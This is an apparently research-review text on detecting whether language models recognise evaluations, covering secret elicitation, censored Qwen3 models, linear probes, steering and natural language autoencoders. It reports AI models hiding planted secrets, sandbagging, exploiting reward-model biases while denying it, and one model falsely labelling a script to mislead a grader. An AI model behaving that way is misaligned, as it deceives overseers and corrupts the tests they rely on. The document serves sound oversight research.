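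The usual explanation for why having the model write as the user works is that training teaches it to keep secrets mainly when it writes as the assistant. Marks and colleagues proposed this in 2025, when they audited a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score answers during training. Starting the assistant's answer for it keeps the model in that role, but a refusal is no longer likely to follow an opening that promises the secret. Writing as the user probably has an extra advantage when the secret is the user's gender, since people know their own gender and rarely have a reason to hide it.

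None of the techniques worked well for eliciting the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues attribute this to training that strongly suppressed one English word. Success improved notably when they combined the two techniques with a request for the word in another language.

The internal methods worked from activations in a middle layer. The logit lens lists the words that would result if those activations were used directly to predict the next word. Another method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into simpler features that researchers can label. The best internal method differed for each secret, so an auditor facing an unknown secret wouldn't know in advance which to trust. The gaps were large. For gender, the auditor reached 87% with feature descriptions but only 66% with the logit lens.

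These methods found the secret word much more often when the model was using it. The logit lens raised the auditor's success rate from 42% to 84% when prompts were ordinary requests for a hint, but the rate was only 4% when prompts demanded the word. A model can refuse to reveal a secret without representing it internally, so the secret may not be in its activations during the refusal. For the same reason, someone checking whether a model recognized a test should look at activations from the task, not only from the point where the assistant denies noticing anything.

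### Censored models

The secrets in these experiments came from a single round of fine-tuning, and Cywiński and colleagues warn that secrets that arise more naturally may be harder to extract. Censorship is a more natural case. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or falsify answers about political subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, but the models occasionally answer correctly, so they have the knowledge.

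Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested two Qwen3 models on 90 questions and compared their answers with more than 1,500 facts drawn from an uncensored model. Having the models write as the user, the most successful technique on the planted secrets, produced lower honesty scores than simply asking. The smaller model tended to stop after a few words. The larger one usually finished the user's message and then wrote the assistant's reply, which was almost always still censored.

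Other ways of leaving the assistant role did work. The researchers dropped the chat format and had the model continue a plain document in which a different, unbiased speaker answers the question. They also put 16 exchanges before the question in which the model answered unrelated questions truthfully. Both techniques greatly improved honesty on three much larger models too, including DeepSeek-R1. Fine-tuning for honest answers was also among the best methods on the Qwen3 models.

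Even filling the conversation with ordinary chat unrelated to truthfulness helped. Casademunt and colleagues suspect that some of the best techniques work by making the model less able to hide information, rather than by making it more honest. If so, auditors could use these techniques without knowing what the model is hiding. But the researchers favoured questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over ones they always refused. The results are therefore weaker evidence about facts that a model always withholds, which might include whether it recognises tests.

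Casademunt and colleagues also found that censored models judged the accuracy of their own answers better when the answers were presented as another model's work. Their verdicts were then nearly as good as an uncensored model's. When asked about its own last answer, the larger Qwen3 model gave more false alarms, and the smaller one called its answers inaccurate more often when they were truthful than when they were untruthful.

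An auditor could present a transcript of a possible test in the same way, as somebody else's conversation. This may get around a trained habit of denial, but it would show only that the model can tell the transcript is a test, not that it recognized the test while it was working.

### Why the user's side may stay silent

Some models are bad at writing the user's part. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, had 11 open models answer a question and then write the user's next message, without giving them its first words. They counted how often the message was a genuine reaction to the answer. Many messages instead repeated the original question or continued in the assistant's voice.

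The rate of genuine reactions depended heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely token, most models produced almost no genuine reactions on a set of school mathematics problems. At temperature 1, the rate for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 0% to 22%, while the rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b stayed at 0.1%. Larger models didn't reliably produce more genuine reactions. The biggest Qwen3.5 model solved 96.8% of the problems, but its rate at temperature 0 was near zero.

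If no simulated user ever mentions a test, the model may not have detected one, or it may be unable to simulate a user at all. Trying the technique first on ordinary conversations would help distinguish these explanations. Supplying the start of the user's message may also help, as it did with the planted secrets, but a start that hints at a test has the same problem as a leading question.

### From planted secrets to recognition of a test

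In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports looking for signs that the model recognised tests, both when it wrote as the user and when it wrote outside the chat format. When the model wrote the user's side of transcripts from tests of harmful behaviour by AI agents, it sometimes had the user say "this is a test" or something similar. In rare cases it wrote instructions for grading the transcript. It sometimes produced similar text for training environments about users' well-being. When it analysed a transcript outside the chat format, it often considered points that a grader might check, such as flattery in personal conversations.

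Anthropic took this as evidence that the model suspected it was in a test or training, and had reasonable guesses about what the test was for. The grading instructions are especially interesting because little evidence about training is available. But Anthropic sees evaluation awareness most consistently in tests like these, so they are a favourable case for the method. Anthropic also claimed only that the grading instructions showed the model was aware such a transcript "could be" part of an evaluation or training.

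The simulated user speaks after the rest of the transcript, so a model that never recognized the test during the task could still produce "this is a test" at the end, simply as a plausible continuation. Changing the speaker gets around the persona's habit of denial, but the model can still reach a conclusion it hadn't reached during the task.

This matters less for a planted secret, which in two of the three families is the same in every conversation. The gender model's secret is always the same gender, for example, so an auditor can sample from hundreds of conversations and combine the results. But an auditor has to establish whether the model recognised a test separately for each conversation. A model that mentions a test in half of all conversations has not shown which ones it had recognised as tests when it acted.

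The encoded instruction is a closer match, because it changes from prompt to prompt, and the techniques recovered it almost perfectly. Here too, the model may not have decoded the instruction until the new text called for it. The scores can't rule this out, because they come from prompts that demanded the secret, and the model mostly responded by refusing or revealing it. If the model answered an ordinary request in Polish or in the style of a telegram, that would show it had already decoded the instruction. Recognizing a test seldom affects a reply so visibly, so an auditor would have to look for signs of it separately, for example by checking whether the model behaves differently when the clues are removed.

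Facts that don't change between conversations, such as which company trained the model or what it remembers about benchmarks, should be easier to recover with these techniques. These facts resemble the user's gender in Cywiński and colleagues' experiment. But none of these studies tried the techniques on them, or on what a model believes about where it is deployed.

### Signs of a false positive or a false negative

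A false positive here means that a method reports recognition which the model did not have while it was working. Several signs point to one:

- The model says "test" nearly as often about real conversations with similar tasks.
- It mentions a test only when the question does, and never in answer to an open question about the user's purpose.
- It justifies its answer with clues that appeared after the decision the auditor cares about, or changes its answer when the auditor cuts the transcript off before that point.
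- A different model writes the same thing when given the same transcript, which suggests that the text alone is enough to prompt it.

A false negative means that the model recognised the test and the method missed it. The signs are different:

- Simulated users repeat the question, stop early or slip into the assistant's voice, even in ordinary conversations.
- The technique also fails to recover a harmless fact that the auditor has put in the prompt and told the assistant to keep to itself.
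- One wording yields "real" and another yields "test" for the same transcript, as happened with GPT-5.4.
- Mentions of a test appear only after many samples, or only at a higher temperature.
- The model's behaviour changes when the auditor removes clues that it is in a test, although its answers about the conversation stay the same.

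## Linear probes for what a model represents about its tests

An auditor who can read a model's activations can use a linear probe instead of asking the model questions. A linear probe uses a fixed direction in activation space to turn each activation into a single score. The auditor can take activations from the middle of a task, before anyone has mentioned a test, and the score doesn't depend on what the assistant persona will say. Developers also use this method; Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, for example, has sections on probing the model's representations of evaluation awareness and on inhibiting them.

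### Building a probe from two averages

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau start from 16 pairs of prompts taken from Hua and colleagues (2025). The prompts in each pair differ only in the situation they describe. One might open with "You are talking to a real user:" and the other with "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". The researchers run every prompt through the model and record the activation at the last token, when the model has read the whole prompt.

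Let *d* be the average activation for the deployment prompts at one layer, and *t* the average for the test prompts. The difference *v* = *d* − *t* leaves out whatever the paired prompts have in common. Dividing *v* by its length gives a direction *u* of length 1. The score for a new activation *a* is *s* = *a* · *u*, the sum of the products of matching entries in *a* and *u*. Higher scores indicate deployment rather than a test. Some researchers subtract in the opposite order, which reverses the signs.

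As an invented example, suppose each activation has two numbers, the deployment average is (1, 3), and the test average is (3, 2). Subtracting the test average from the deployment average gives (−2, 1), and dividing by its length, about 2.236, gives the direction (−0.894, 0.447). The deployment average scores 0.45 and the test average −1.79, so the midpoint is −0.67. A new activation of (2.5, 2.5) scores −1.12, which is below the midpoint, so the probe classifies it as a test.

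An activation of (3.5, 4.5) also scores −1.12, although it is far from both averages. The score depends only on position along the chosen direction. A probe will therefore give a confident-looking number for any text, even text unrelated to the prompts used to build it.

The midpoint is the simplest threshold, but prompts that announce a test may score very differently from ordinary ones. Researchers usually choose the threshold that maximises Youden's *J* on a separate set of labelled prompts. *J* is the share of tests the probe flags, plus the share of real conversations it does not flag, minus one. AUROC can be computed without a threshold, but an auditor needs one to judge a single conversation.

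Researchers also have to choose a layer, because each layer yields its own direction. Trying every layer and keeping the best is reasonable, but the best layer's score is somewhat inflated if it comes from the same prompts used to choose the layer.

### One large model, then fifteen

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built 480 probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, by pairing each of its 80 layers with each of six training datasets. The dataset that generalised best consists of questions, such as whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated, each with the answer "Yes" or "No" already filled in. The researchers took the difference between the activations at the two answers.

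The test set was 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, each labelled as testing or deployment. The probe at the best layer for the yes-or-no questions reached an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction and 0.584 for prompt length alone. The layer was chosen using the same 400 prompts, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Nguyen and colleagues then ran this probe on existing tests of deception. It classified all the prompts about insider trading as tests, along with 94% of those about sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) and 81% of those about role-playing. In a fourth set, which had short descriptions of more lifelike situations, it classified 37% as tests. They took these results as a sign that current safety tests look artificial to models. However, the probe also gave test-like scores to real users' maths questions when these resembled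 benchmark problems.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters and reported that larger models represent tests more clearly. The reported relationship is a power law, meaning that the strength of the signal grows in proportion to some power of the model's size.

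That claim is weaker than the title suggests. Chaudhary and colleagues measured how far each model's best AUROC was from 0.5 in either direction, so a probe scoring 0.3 counted as much as one scoring 0.7. A score of 0.3 does show that the activations differ, but an auditor relying on that probe would usually rank a test and a real conversation the wrong way round. Larger models also tend to have more layers, and so more chances of a high best score. The main analysis left out Alibaba's Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend. Chaudhary and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the models' earlier exposure to benchmarks.

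*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of probe on 35 open models and found no such regularity. The highest AUROC, 0.860, came from a model with only 1 billion parameters. Models whose activations separated tests from deployment more clearly were also no better at classifying transcripts when asked, with a correlation of −0.11 between the two measures. An auditor therefore can't use a model's answers to estimate how well a probe will work on it, or vice versa.

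### What six models represented and what they wrote

Heidari and colleagues compared probe scores with what models wrote. They used six open models: two sizes each of Qwen3 and Olmo3, plus Gemma4-31B and Nemotron3-49B. The test prompts came from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, and the deployment prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. In every model, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7, while random directions stayed near 0.5 at all layers.

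The signal, however, varied across layers and models. AUROC fell below 0.5 at several layers, especially in the Olmo models, and Nemotron's probe worked only in the first few layers. When the researchers averaged Nemotron's probe scores over all the tokens in a prompt, its middle layers separated the two groups but ranked them in reverse, with an AUROC of about 0.3. A threshold set on mathematics and trivia benchmarks then misclassified most MASK prompts and WildChat conversations. If the probe's direction represented being tested, all the benchmarks should have fallen on the same side of the threshold.

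Each model then answered 1,000 MASK prompts three times, and GPT-5.4 rated from 0 to 3 how clearly the text showed awareness of an evaluation. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs scored 0. However, a looser scale from 0 to 100 gave positive scores to 57–67% of outputs from the Olmo models given further training, mostly for reasoning about a role or an instruction. The researchers read 80 outputs that scored 0 on the strict scale and at least 75 on the loose one, and only four explicitly mentioned an evaluation.

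The probes mostly did not give more test-like scores to the prompts that led a model to mention a test, which they should do if they detect what leads to such mentions. The correlation between probe scores and ratings was below 0.19 in all six models, whichever layer the researchers used, and a random direction did better in four of them. The probe did better in Qwen3-32B (0.188, against 0.134 for a random direction) and Olmo3-7B (0.159 against 0.124).

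Correlations could not have been high, because almost all the ratings were zero. Nemotron had non-zero ratings on about 5 of its 3,000 outputs, so even a probe that ranked those 5 first would have reached a correlation of only about 0.07. For Olmo3-32B, with 6.1% of ratings above zero, the maximum is about 0.41. The comparison with random directions is therefore more informative than the correlation of 0.19. But that comparison covers only MASK prompts, so it can't show whether the probe predicts mentions across a mixture of tests and real conversations.

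One explanation is that the models recognised the tests without mentioning it in their outputs, which would make the recognition latent knowledge. But the results would look the same if the models had seldom recognised a test and the probe had responded to some other difference between MASK and WildChat.

The developer of the Olmo models publishes checkpoints from several stages of training, so we can see when the signal appears. The base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to imitate example answers, preference training teaches it to favour some answers over others, and the final stage produces a reasoning model. The table gives the share of outputs rated above 0.

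| Training stage | Olmo3-7B | Olmo3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After preference training | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Final reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The probe already separated tests from deployment in the base models, improved after supervised fine-tuning, and changed little after that. The directions from the three later stages were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, where 1 means the same direction. Their similarity to the base model's direction was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one.

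The distinction thus exists before anyone trains an assistant persona, much as the SmartVault's predictor represents tampering before anyone attaches a reporter. However, distinguishing exam questions from chat also helps a network predict text, whether or not it represents anyone as being tested. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found a parallel to the larger model's later rise in mentions. On harmful requests, the rates were similar after the first two stages of further training and much higher after reinforcement learning.

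### Steering as a test of whether the model uses the information

A probe shows that an outsider can decode a distinction from the activations. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* stresses that this doesn't show that the model uses the distinction. For example, activations may reveal a prompt's length even if the length doesn't affect the model's decision. Steering along the probe's direction is one way to check, because a change in behaviour shows that the direction can at least influence what the model does.

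Heidari and colleagues found that steering toward the test side made models mention evaluation more. The average rating rose by up to 1.5 points on the 0-to-3 scale in Qwen3-8B and 0.7 in Olmo3-7B, but only 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Qwen3-32B responded irregularly and sometimes produced no text. Steering toward deployment could hardly reduce mentions because they were already so rare. At full strength, the added vector was as long as the model's average activation, which is probably far more than the natural difference between a test and a real conversation. The increase in mentions also doesn't show that the models based any other decision on being in a test.

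*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) provides evidence about decisions. Abdelnabi and Salem trained probes to distinguish passages in the models' own reasoning that suggested the user might be testing the model from passages that simply worked on the task. They then steered the models by adding the probe's direction to the 800 weight rows most closely aligned with it. In QwQ-32B, this raised the share of outputs showing test awareness from 17.7% to 57.9% or lowered it to 0.8%.

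They then gave the models 150 harmful tasks, such as forging a university transcript with a document tool. The table shows how often each model carried out the version that named a real institution.

| Model | Steered away from awareness | Unchanged | Steered toward awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% |

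QwQ and Distill-Qwen did more harm when steered toward awareness of being tested, perhaps because a test seems to have no real consequences. Qwen3 did more harm when steered away from it, which suggests that suspecting a test had made it less harmful. Testers therefore can't assume that recognizing a test makes a model look safer. Abdelnabi and Salem saw no significant change in compliance on two other sets of harmful prompts, though they used another model to judge compliance on those sets.

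The effects of steering varied in other experiments. Donnelly and colleagues report that when Hua and colleagues took a model trained to add type hints to its code only during evaluations and steered it toward deployment, it added them less often. Nayan and colleagues found that steering a single layer barely affected how well three models told tests from deployment. When they steered three layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of harmful requests shifted by 7.5 percentage points, up when they steered toward evaluation and down when they steered toward deployment. Steering in random directions had no such effect.

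Nguyen and colleagues tried to undo sandbagging in Llama-3.3-70B, which answered 58.6% of questions about hazardous subjects correctly, but only 15.6% when told to underperform. Steering with the probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. They also steered with labelled features from a sparse autoencoder. The best feature recovered 25%, but one labelled as Japanese emoticons recovered 22%. If they hadn't tested unrelated features, they might have credited the whole improvement to features about tests and deception.

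### Small effects, and effects by another route

Even in a well-controlled experiment, a change in behaviour may not come from recognizing the test. Feng and colleagues point out that a direction for evaluation awareness may overlap with one for refusal, so steering could change refusals directly. They looked for neurons whose activity differed between sentences that mention a test and the rest of the same reasoning. Such mentions initially occurred at rates between 12.6% and 51.8%, and fixing 5,000 of these neurons at their usual values cut the rate to at most 1.4%. Doing the same to random neurons had little effect.

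In QwQ-32B, refusals also fell, even in outputs that never mentioned a test. Feng and colleagues attributed only 4–10% of the drop to the loss of written mentions of testing. When they repeated the intervention but preserved the neurons' contribution along the refusal direction, about half of the lost refusals returned, while the mentions stayed suppressed. So roughly half of the apparent effect of awareness was the intervention's direct effect on refusal.

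This experiment's results for QwQ conflict with Abdelnabi and Salem's. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested made it refuse less in one experiment and carry out fewer harmful tasks in the other. The experiments used different tasks and interventions, and either difference could explain the conflict. Until someone resolves it, neither result is good evidence of how recognizing a test affects QwQ.

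In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) compared open reasoning models' own outputs and also inserted text into the models' reasoning, according to Heidari and colleagues. Donnelly and colleagues report that adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers. This fits the 4–10% in Feng's experiment.

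Heidari and colleagues also cite Aranguri and Bloom, who found that such remarks raised the refusal rate of the model Kimi K2.5, and Schoen and colleagues, who found in experiments that reasoning about evaluation reduced covert actions. The effect probably varies with the model and with how much incentive the task gives it to misbehave.

More importantly for latent knowledge, Knecht and colleagues changed what models wrote about tests. Deleting a sentence from the reasoning leaves the clues in the prompt that led the model to write it, so the model can use them to represent the test again. Recognition that the model never puts into words could therefore have a large effect even if the sentence has a small one. A small effect from the sentence does count against using mentions of tests to measure how much recognition has distorted a test's results.

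### Detecting a test or detecting its layout

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Viliana Devbunova separated a prompt's purpose from its format. She trained one probe in the usual way, to distinguish benchmark questions from real users' requests. She trained a second on those two groups plus user requests rewritten as benchmark questions and conversational lines from a test of dialogue comprehension. The table shows the share of each group that each probe of Llama-3.1-8B labelled as tests.

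| Prompts | Probe trained on two groups | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational lines from a test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The ordinary probe had learned to detect layout. Rewriting requests in a formal, academic tone while keeping their structure barely changed the probe's output.

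Devbunova takes the other probe's success as a sign that it had learned the context, which may be too generous. A single line of dialogue from a comprehension test need not contain anything that reveals a test, so a probe that labels all such lines as tests may have learned only to recognise their source. Neither probe labelled any prompt from two benchmarks of harmful requests as a test, which is also odd for a detector of evaluations.

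This objection applies less to probes built from matched pairs, because both prompts in a pair have the same layout. But researchers still evaluate these probes on benchmarks and real chats, which Heidari and colleagues acknowledge differ in topic, style and length as well as purpose. The model's representation of an evaluation may also include the layout of benchmarks, since many evaluations have that layout. If so, a matched-pair probe would score a multiple-choice question as test-like even when a student had pasted it in for homework help.

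Small models seem to rely especially on such features. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* found that formatting and artificial-looking inputs made up over 90% of the reasons given by models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, and about 60% near 12 billion. Rewriting prompts to remove these clues changed the models' verdict from "evaluation" to "deployment" 48% of the time on average, compared with 27% for steering alone.

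Nayan and colleagues have some evidence that a probe can work without relying on a prompt's exact wording. Rewording prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset cut one model's accuracy at classifying them from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the reworded versions. The probe could still have relied on subject matter, which rewording doesn't change.

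Auditors can check for this by running the probe on real requests that look like tests. If the probe classifies most of them as tests, a high score on an actual test is weak evidence that the model recognised it.

### From announced tests to subtle ones

A probe trained on prompts that say "You are talking to an AI evaluator" relies on the hope that what works in easy cases will carry over to hard ones, as does ARC's reporter trained on clumsy tampering. Those prompts state the fact so plainly that the network is very likely to detect it, so truth labels and belief labels should nearly always agree. But a direction that stands for "this text mentions an evaluator" fits the prompt pairs just as well as one that stands for "someone is testing me". The two directions give different readings only in tests that the prompt doesn't disclose, which are the ones an auditor cares about.

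Training a probe on the model's own reasoning, as Abdelnabi and Salem did, gives labels closer to what the model believes. These labels exist only where the model has written down its suspicion, so using the probe to detect unstated recognition again requires generalising from easy cases to hard ones. Donnelly and colleagues tried both kinds of probe on a model trained to mark the tests it recognised, and neither consistently beat chance. Training probes only on consistency between statements removes the need for such labels, but also the help they give in finding the right direction in the model's activations.

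A linear probe has an advantage over more powerful ways of reading activations because it can only add up what is already there, which leaves it little scope to detect a test that the model has not recognized. It can still add up separate clues that the model represents but has not connected, such as a fictional company name and a suspiciously tidy set of files. A high score would then show only that the activations contained enough evidence to identify the test, and the auditor would mistake this for recognition by the model.

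For that reason, a probe's score is better evidence when the model's behaviour changes along with it. Suppose the auditor removes the clues from a test, the score moves toward deployment, and the model begins to misbehave. If steering the model along the probe's direction by about the same amount on the original test has the same effect, and steering equally far in random directions does not, then the network probably uses what the probe detects. None of the studies here ran all of these steps on tests that a model recognised without saying so.

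The method suits other facts about a model's situation less well. A model's developer is the same in every conversation, so subtracting one average from the other removes that fact. An auditor would instead have to contrast true and false statements about the developer, which measures how the model represents those statements. Whether the current output will be used in a training update does vary, and a developer could build a probe for it from recorded training runs and ordinary use. The pairs that Heidari and colleagues used contrast only real users with evaluators, and it is unclear which of the two a model would group a training grader with.

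## Translating activations into readable text

A linear probe can detect only a concept that the auditor has already chosen, and the auditor can choose the wrong one, as OpenAI's researchers did when they contrasted "evaluation" with "deployment" in o3. The natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic published in May 2026, turns activations into ordinary prose, so the auditor doesn't have to choose a concept first. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a more compact form, which in this case is a few short passages of English. Training one requires neither truth labels nor belief labels, so it is possible despite the shortage of belief labels.

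### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. The researchers insert an activation from the model under study at one position in that prompt, in place of the numbers that would normally represent a word. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor, which is cut off after the layer that produced the activation, reads these passages. A simple learned formula then converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

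Let *h* be the original activation, *z* the text that the verbalizer writes about it, and *R*(*z*) the reconstructor's guess. Training minimises the average squared distance between the activation and the guess:

*L* = E‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

The average covers activations from a large body of text and the descriptions the verbalizer samples for each. The reconstructor learns by regression to predict the original activations. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the reconstructor's error is smaller.

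The researchers report quality as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where *h̄* is the average activation:

FVE = 1 − *L* / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Always guessing the average, whatever the text, would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. If guessing the average gave an error of 1.0 and the reconstructor's error was 0.3, the score would be 0.7. The autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

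The loss doesn't require the text to be readable, or even to be about the activation. The verbalizer could use any code that the reconstructor could decode. The text stays readable because of how training starts. The researchers cut passages off at random places and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the cut. They trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. The verbalizer therefore already wrote English when reinforcement learning began, and a penalty discouraged it from drifting far from that style. In some early runs without this start, the text gradually turned into gibberish while the reconstruction score kept rising.

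This starting point resembles ARC's human simulator, with Claude Opus 4.5 in place of the human. Opus 4.5 never saw the activations, so the verbalizer first learns to write what an outside reader would guess the model is thinking. Reinforcement learning should then make the text closer to what the activation contains, because more accurate text improves reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that the descriptions introduce unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

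Paraphrasing the verbalizer's text, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the text's meaning rather than in a code hidden in its wording.

### Recognition of tests that Opus 4.6 left unmentioned

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will resort to blackmail when it learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined and never mentioned in its written reasoning that this might be a test. However, the translations of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

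To measure such recognition more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and translated the activation at each one. Another model judged whether each translation referred to a test, and its judgments matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 hand-graded examples. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of its 50 translations was judged to refer to a test.

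Nobody can directly observe what Opus 4.6 believed, so the researchers changed the conditions in three ways that should change the belief and checked whether the measure changed with it. They first compared tests with real use. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems. The measure was under 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

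The 5% line comes from 50 real sessions with Anthropic's coding assistant. The method flagged 2 of them, both about designing evaluations, and the researchers treated that 4% as a rough noise level. With only 50 sessions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. SWE-bench Verified, at 26%, is clearly different from real coding work, but an evaluation at 6% is not. Readings were also low on real conversations that contained harmful requests or attempts to get around the model's safeguards, so alarming subject matter alone does not explain the results on safety tests.

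For the second change, the researchers steered the model at every layer, using a direction taken from a prompt announcing a test and a matched control prompt. On all six evaluations they tried, steering toward the test side raised the measure and steering away lowered it. This is the weakest of the three checks because the steering vector goes into the layer that the verbalizer reads, so the verbalizer may just be describing the vector.

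For the third, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just run the experiment in a lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they object to calling it a belief. A state that tracked only how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it has a benchmark's formatting, would move in the same direction under all three changes. Some of the translations counted as showing awareness support their objection. One from SWE-bench reads "Consistent with swebench task format", and a model could detect that format without believing it was being tested.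 The same doubt about layout applies to linear probes. The sentence about a constructed scenario is harder to explain this way, because it describes somebody's purpose.

The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers read. Suppose each token of an ordinary conversation independently had a 0.08% chance of a translation that counted as aware. Reading 50 tokens would flag about 4% of these conversations, and reading 500 would flag about a third. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their rule arbitrary and recommend the measure only for comparing evaluations or conditions. A reading of 20% does not mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

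On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which Opus 4.6 mentioned its suspicion in its output. This is partly because the 50 sampled tokens are a small part of a response several thousand tokens long, and the remark about a test takes up little of that response. But the researchers also found that translations of tokens right next to the remark did not express awareness. The method can miss a suspicion that the model has just put into words, so a low reading is poor evidence that a model believed a situation was real.

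The researchers still prefer translations to asking the model afterwards. The verbalizer receives one activation instead of the whole transcript, and they speculate that this leaves it less room for new inferences. Its reward for describing the activation fully also doesn't depend on the model's honesty. They planned to include the measure in later pre-release audits. The 26% can't be compared with the 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, which comes from a judge's ten-point scale.

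### Unspoken reasoning about a grader

In the clearest example from training, where a grader was likely, Claude Mythos Preview falsely labelled its script as free of macros. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the translations of its activations described the variable as a trick to mislead the grader.

They looked for evidence that such content affects behaviour by giving Opus 4.6 a toy problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model always gave an odd number without that line, but with it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The translations included references to the reward for even numbers and to a possible alignment test, along with deliberation over whether to give an odd or even number.

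The researchers then edited the translations, replacing "rewarded" with "penalized". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a steering direction. Adding this direction at a single token of the system prompt increased the frequency of odd answers more effectively than adding a random direction. An earlier experiment had used the same procedure to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", which worked about half the time. The edit about rewards contained no odd number, whereas the rhyme edit contained the word the researchers wanted the model to produce, so the rhyme direction might only have made that word more likely.

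Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, in which the model responds to the edit as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. The state might then be a representation of the instructions rather than a belief. The weaker reading is enough for eliciting latent knowledge. A bigger limitation is that the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

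### Auditing a model that exploits its reward model

The reward is explicit in the toy problem. A harder case is a model whose knowledge of its scoring comes from its weights. Marks and colleagues built one from Claude Haiku 3.5 in 2025. They first trained it on text that included made-up documents about a fictional Oxford paper. The paper lists 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as rewarding chocolate in recipes and penalizing advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

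This is the closest thing to a label for what a model believes about its training. The researchers know what the model has learned about how its answers are scored because they planted that knowledge. The model shows it by putting chocolate in recipes, but denies it when describing itself.

Bricken and colleagues had already tested an automated auditor on this model. It succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained on other text. The successful autoencoder may therefore have mostly helped the auditor search for incriminating documents, which might be very rare or absent in a real audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder on generic text only. Their auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the model and use various combinations of tools. To win, it had to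 go beyond finding the chocolate and establish that the model knew its habits exploited documented biases of reward models.

Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor won between 12% and 15% of the time with the natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it. In a typical win, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, translated activations from across the reply and found descriptions of "known reward model biases". These descriptions appeared most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

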